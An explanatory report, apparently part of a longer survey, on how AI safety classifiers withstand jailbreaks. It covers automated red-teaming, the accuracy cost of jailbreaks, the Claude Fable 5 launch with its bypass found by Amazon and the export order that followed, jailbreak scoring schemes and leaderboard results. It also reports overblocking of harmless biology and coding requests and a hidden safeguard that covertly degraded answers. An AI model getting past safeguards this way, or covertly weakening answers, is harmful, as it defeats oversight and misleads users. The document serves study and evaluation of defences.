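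Automation also makes hours of human effort a less useful measure of robustness, because a classifier that has withstood 1,700 hours of human attack may still fail within two days of automated attack. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a bounty in which people spent 430 hours attacking a biology classifier. They found a severe bypass for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three more. Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built on Claude, found more severe bypasses than people had in 23 of 24 biology tests and tied in the other. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, Anvil took no more than 48 hours.

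Less determined searches still find no universal jailbreaks in some models. *AI Security Leaderboard* searched both at random and with expert guidance, and in August 2026 reported none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in one domain, so its results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. They do show that some companies' safeguards are far harder to break than others'.

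### What a bypass costs the attacker

An attacker who gets past a classifier may still receive a poor answer, because the bypass itself can make the model perform worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to judge dangerous answers. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. They defined the jailbreak tax as

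tax = (accuracy without refusal training − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without refusal training,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. If a model normally gets 90% right and a jailbroken one gets 45%, the tax is 50%.

Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Attacks that were about equally successful at getting an answer could have very different taxes, so attack success rate alone is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains.

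Cunningham and colleagues saw the same variation with two attacks on the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%, so the second attack removed most of the model's ability to answer these questions.

Jailbreaks make models less accurate, which gives defenders some protection, but this loss is shrinking as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. Weaker models often failed to understand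 the disguised request, while stronger ones had little trouble. Tasks that need several steps of reasoning suffered more than recall of facts. The average loss was still 40% in a preliminary test on an agent task.

Attackers can choose the working jailbreak that reduces the model's capability least, so that jailbreak matters more than the average one. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic ran the UK institute's automated attack against the company's deployed classifiers, using only queries and no access to weights. Depending on the model, the attack got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifier, and Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy. Prompts that evaded the classifier more successfully did not degrade the answers more. The evasion rate includes every exchange the classifier did not block, whether or not the model gave a harmful answer, so the rate of harmful answers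 could be lower. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe to release.

### A narrower task and a stricter standard

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether jailbreaks are easier to prevent when a policy forbids only one thing, in this case helping users make a bomb. Every defence they tried failed at least one test. The defences included the leading models of the time, versions fine-tuned to resist jailbreaks, five existing classifiers and a new classifier of their own.

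The attackers could see token probabilities and the instructions given to the model and the classifier, but not weights. The researchers judged the answers themselves instead of using an automatic grader, to avoid the circularity that Rando and colleagues later described.

Researchers tested classifiers by measuring how strict the threshold would have to be to stop every successful attack. They considered a classifier broken if it would then refuse more than 5% of ordinary harmless requests. A classifier based on GPT-4o could stop three kinds of attack while refusing at most 0.24% of harmless requests, but would have had to refuse all of them to stop a fourth. The researchers' own classifier missed one of 321 known jailbreaks, which counted as total failure because it gave only a yes or no and had no threshold to tighten. In a public challenge, people got past it six times in more than 3,000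 attempts.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues concluded that jailbreak defence is unsolved even for one narrow subject. Weeks later, Sharma and colleagues, a group that included several of the same researchers, called defending against universal jailbreaks tractable. Better methods explain some of the difference, since the 2025 classifiers were trained on large amounts of synthetic data and the 2024 one relied on written instructions. But the two studies also counted failure differently. One miss among 321 known jailbreaks was enough for the bomb classifier to fail, whereas Anthropic's prototype passed despite nine reports that each answered more than six of the ten questions. The stricter standard is right when a single answer could do serious harm. Anthropic's standard makes sense only for projects where an attacker needs many good answers and cannot get the missing ones elsewhere.

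## What happened when classifiers guarded public models

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of a single partial bypass, although nobody had reported a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier behind deliberately strict classifiers.

### The launch

Anthropic's June 9 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes two products built on the same model. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

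A false alarm inconveniences the user less under this arrangement than if the request were refused, so an operator can tolerate more false alarms. Anthropic expected the classifiers to catch some harmless requests and reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Its earlier cascade with a probe had flagged 0.05% of queries, but a session can contain many queries. If sessions averaged ten queries and flags fell at random, 5% of sessions would mean about 0.5% of queries, ten times the earlier rate.

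Flags were concentrated in certain subjects. Anthropic intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026). That probably explains the refusals of medical questions that Okonkwo and colleagues could not account for. A doctor could have lost access to the new model for most of their work, though people who never asked about biology or security may have noticed nothing.

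Complaints began within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that customers were getting refusals to harmless questions. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". These anecdotes confirm that false alarms happened, but not how often.

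*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the safeguards distorted independent benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions mentioned earlier, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, at least three times the share of sessions that Anthropic reported. Benchmarks probably contain more science and security than ordinary use does, so both figures could be right.

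### The safety margin

After the dispute, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained the strict setting as a "safety margin". The cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). They also block ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. The safety margin is a further band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers also block. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

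A wider margin means a lower threshold. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.9, an ambiguous one 0.7 and a probably harmless one 0.5, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.3. With the threshold at 0.65, the disguised harmful request scores 0.6 and passes. With the threshold at 0.45, the classifier still blocks it, and the jailbreak gets only the ambiguous and probably harmless requests through. But the classifier now also blocks people who send the probably harmless request without a jailbreak.

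The margin helps only against jailbreaks that lower the score a little. No reasonable threshold would stop an attack that scores below most harmless prompts, as SAA did with HiddenDetect on Llama-3.

### Hidden and visible safeguards

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing cutting-edge language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the safeguard to page 13 of the system card, Anthropic's account of the model's safety tests and safeguards.

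Goldman describes a backlash that began within hours and included researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Their main objection was that someone could receive a deliberately poor answer and mistake it for the model's best. Anthropic apologised the next day and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as the others did.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so developers need time to make it robust before release. According to Anthropic, a hidden safeguard can cover a narrower range of requests, so the company could release it quickly and expect very few false alarms.

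The argument is sound but incomplete. Hiding a safeguard slows down attackers who are testing guesses, though it doesn't stop them, because they can compare the answer with one from another model. It also keeps honest users from noticing and reporting false alarms, so outsiders could not have checked whether false alarms really were rare. Visible safeguards can inconvenience those users too. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the classifiers.

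### The Amazon report and the export controls

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the finding on a call with White House officials on June 11. The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials. The government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. On the afternoon of June 12, the government sent an export-control order and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

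The order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the defenders it had built Mythos 5 for.

Anthropic says Amazon's method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company trained a new classifier to block this. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

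The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of that increase, so outsiders cannot calculate how many programmers are inconvenienced for each attack stopped. The 99% figure also covers only a fixed attack that the developers already knew about. Adding examples of one attack to MTK made it worse at catching others on some models. Only tests on other attacks and on new variants of this one could show how well the new classifier generalises. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

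### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three grades. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests within the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of such behaviour. Anthropic graded Amazon's finding, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then, as minor.

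Its main evidence came from trying the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the vulnerabilities in the report. All eight models tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, an attacker gained little from the bypass. The new classifier would also prevent little, because it passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities.

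These comparisons show that what Amazon's researchers found needed no special ability, but they don't show what the technique would have produced on software that weaker models cannot analyse.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, supported Anthropic. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. According to The Decoder, she considered the method a way of prompting that defenders use rather than a jailbreak. She is an outside expert, but she reviewed the report at Anthropic's request.

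David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI and crypto czar, took the opposite view, arguing that a bypass which lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, Tom's Hardware reports. In a separate Fortune article (2026), he says the government asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware also cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion did play a part, the order doesn't reliably show how dangerous officials thought the bypass itself was.

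The disagreement resembles the one between the bomb study and Anthropic's red-team trials. Sacks cared that the safeguards had failed on a kind of request they were supposed to stop, while Anthropic cared how much the failure added to what attackers could already do. A developer that expects some jailbreaks will prefer to measure that added capability, but the result is harder to verify because somebody has to establish what every other available tool can do.

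Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a common way to score jailbreaks. Anthropic's proposal has four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks that it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is high if little skill or few attempts are enough to turn it into an attack.
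- Discoverability is high if the technique is already widely known.

Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain, based on Anthropic's evidence. But company officials had told the government that the bypass was relatively simple, according to Axios. They meant this as reassurance, yet a simple technique scores higher for ease of weaponisation under the proposal. The overall rating therefore depends on how much weight each criterion gets. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rank software flaws.

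### Narrowing the biology classifier

On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on newly generated data. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology.

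Such a large drop in two months suggests that most of these false alarms came from a hurried policy rather than a basic limit of classifiers. The remaining ones look harder to remove. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which makes it unusable for professional drug research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with such work could read the same whoever sent it. Anthropic therefore vets users through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to models with looser safeguards.

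The company says the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish detection rates from before and after the change. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing requests better and how much came from letting more of them through.

Security teams have a similar complaint. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow down the people responding to an attack, while the attackers work without such limits.

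### FAR.AI's test of four models

Most of the figures about Fable 5 so far come from Anthropic, which chose what to measure and publish. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models. It used the interfaces that the companies sell to developers, so the results reflect each company's classifiers as well as its model.

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. The researchers first tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects. If it succeeded on at least half of a subject's requests, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it passed that stage, on all 72 in the subject. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests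 in any one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

For cybersecurity alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 fell to $24. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that these prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

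The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large for chance or grader error to explain. FAR.AI credits the stronger pair's robustness to more than a year of work on layered defences, including classifiers. That is plausible, but the models also differ in safety training, and the test did not disable the layers one at a time.

The zeros are much weaker evidence than the large counts. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share of working combinations could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. *AI Security Leaderboard* puts the number of possible combinations at over 100 million, so 0.3% would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because they cost too much to run at this scale. These include the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, which had already beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers.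 According to Fable 5's own launch announcement, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, even though a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours had found none.

The biology results need particular caution. FAR.AI's grader missed 33% of harmful biology responses, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would have an expected score of about 67%, too low to count as universal. The grader presumably misses fewer of the most detailed responses, since the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. In cybersecurity the grader missed only 11.4%, so finding no universal jailbreaks there is stronger evidence of a robust defence. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology queries, which would make any system hard to jailbreak. The test used only harmful requests, so the leaderboard doesn't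 penalise this overblocking.

A newer comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking the safeguards after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. The actual number of attempts needed is probably higher for both, because when one attempt fails, others are more likely to fail too.

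Jailbreaks can also exist without becoming public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find them have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies. Gleave runs FAR.AI and so has an interest in better reporting arrangements, but if they are right, there are more jailbreaks than the known count suggests. A company could even look safer because it makes reporting difficult. Anthropic opened a new reporting programme for Fable 5 when the model returned, which may raise the number of known jailbreaks without making the model any easier to jailbreak.

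### Refusals by the model and by the system around it

FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out false alarms. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on December 1, 2026, is meant to include them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. One of the five evaluations behind the score tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used.

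The index's testers reach closed models through each provider's own service, so a block by the provider's classifier counts as a refusal. They run open models on their own machines with no safety classifier, as a determined attacker would. This fairly compares what attackers can get, but it underrates the safety of an open model that a company hosts behind a good filter.

The launch article also distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals by the provider's system. This matters to anyone relying on a score, because a provider can replace a classifier without changing the model. Anthropic did so twice in Fable 5's first two months, and each replacement changed which requests users could get answered. Customers who access the same model another way may also encounter different safeguards.

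Some evidence suggests that most of Anthropic's refusals of biology prompts come from the system around the model rather than the model itself. *RefusalBench* compared 18 leading models on biological research prompts and found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as elsewhere. That multiple is very uncertain, with an interval of 6 to 78 when the analysis allows for each model behaving similarly across prompts. Of Anthropic's strict refusals, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which fits a standard block better than case-by-case decisions by the model.

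Models that refused more often were not necessarily better at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* measured this ability with Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. Yet Grok 4.5, a later model in the same series as Grok 4.20, was the easiest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but a model may recognise plainly dangerous requests well and still fail when someone disguises them.

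No single ranking measures both abilities and the burden on harmless users. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The Safety Index avoids part of this problem by covering only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Its scores are therefore little help with requests such as finding software vulnerabilities, which were the subject of a dispute between Anthropic and the government.
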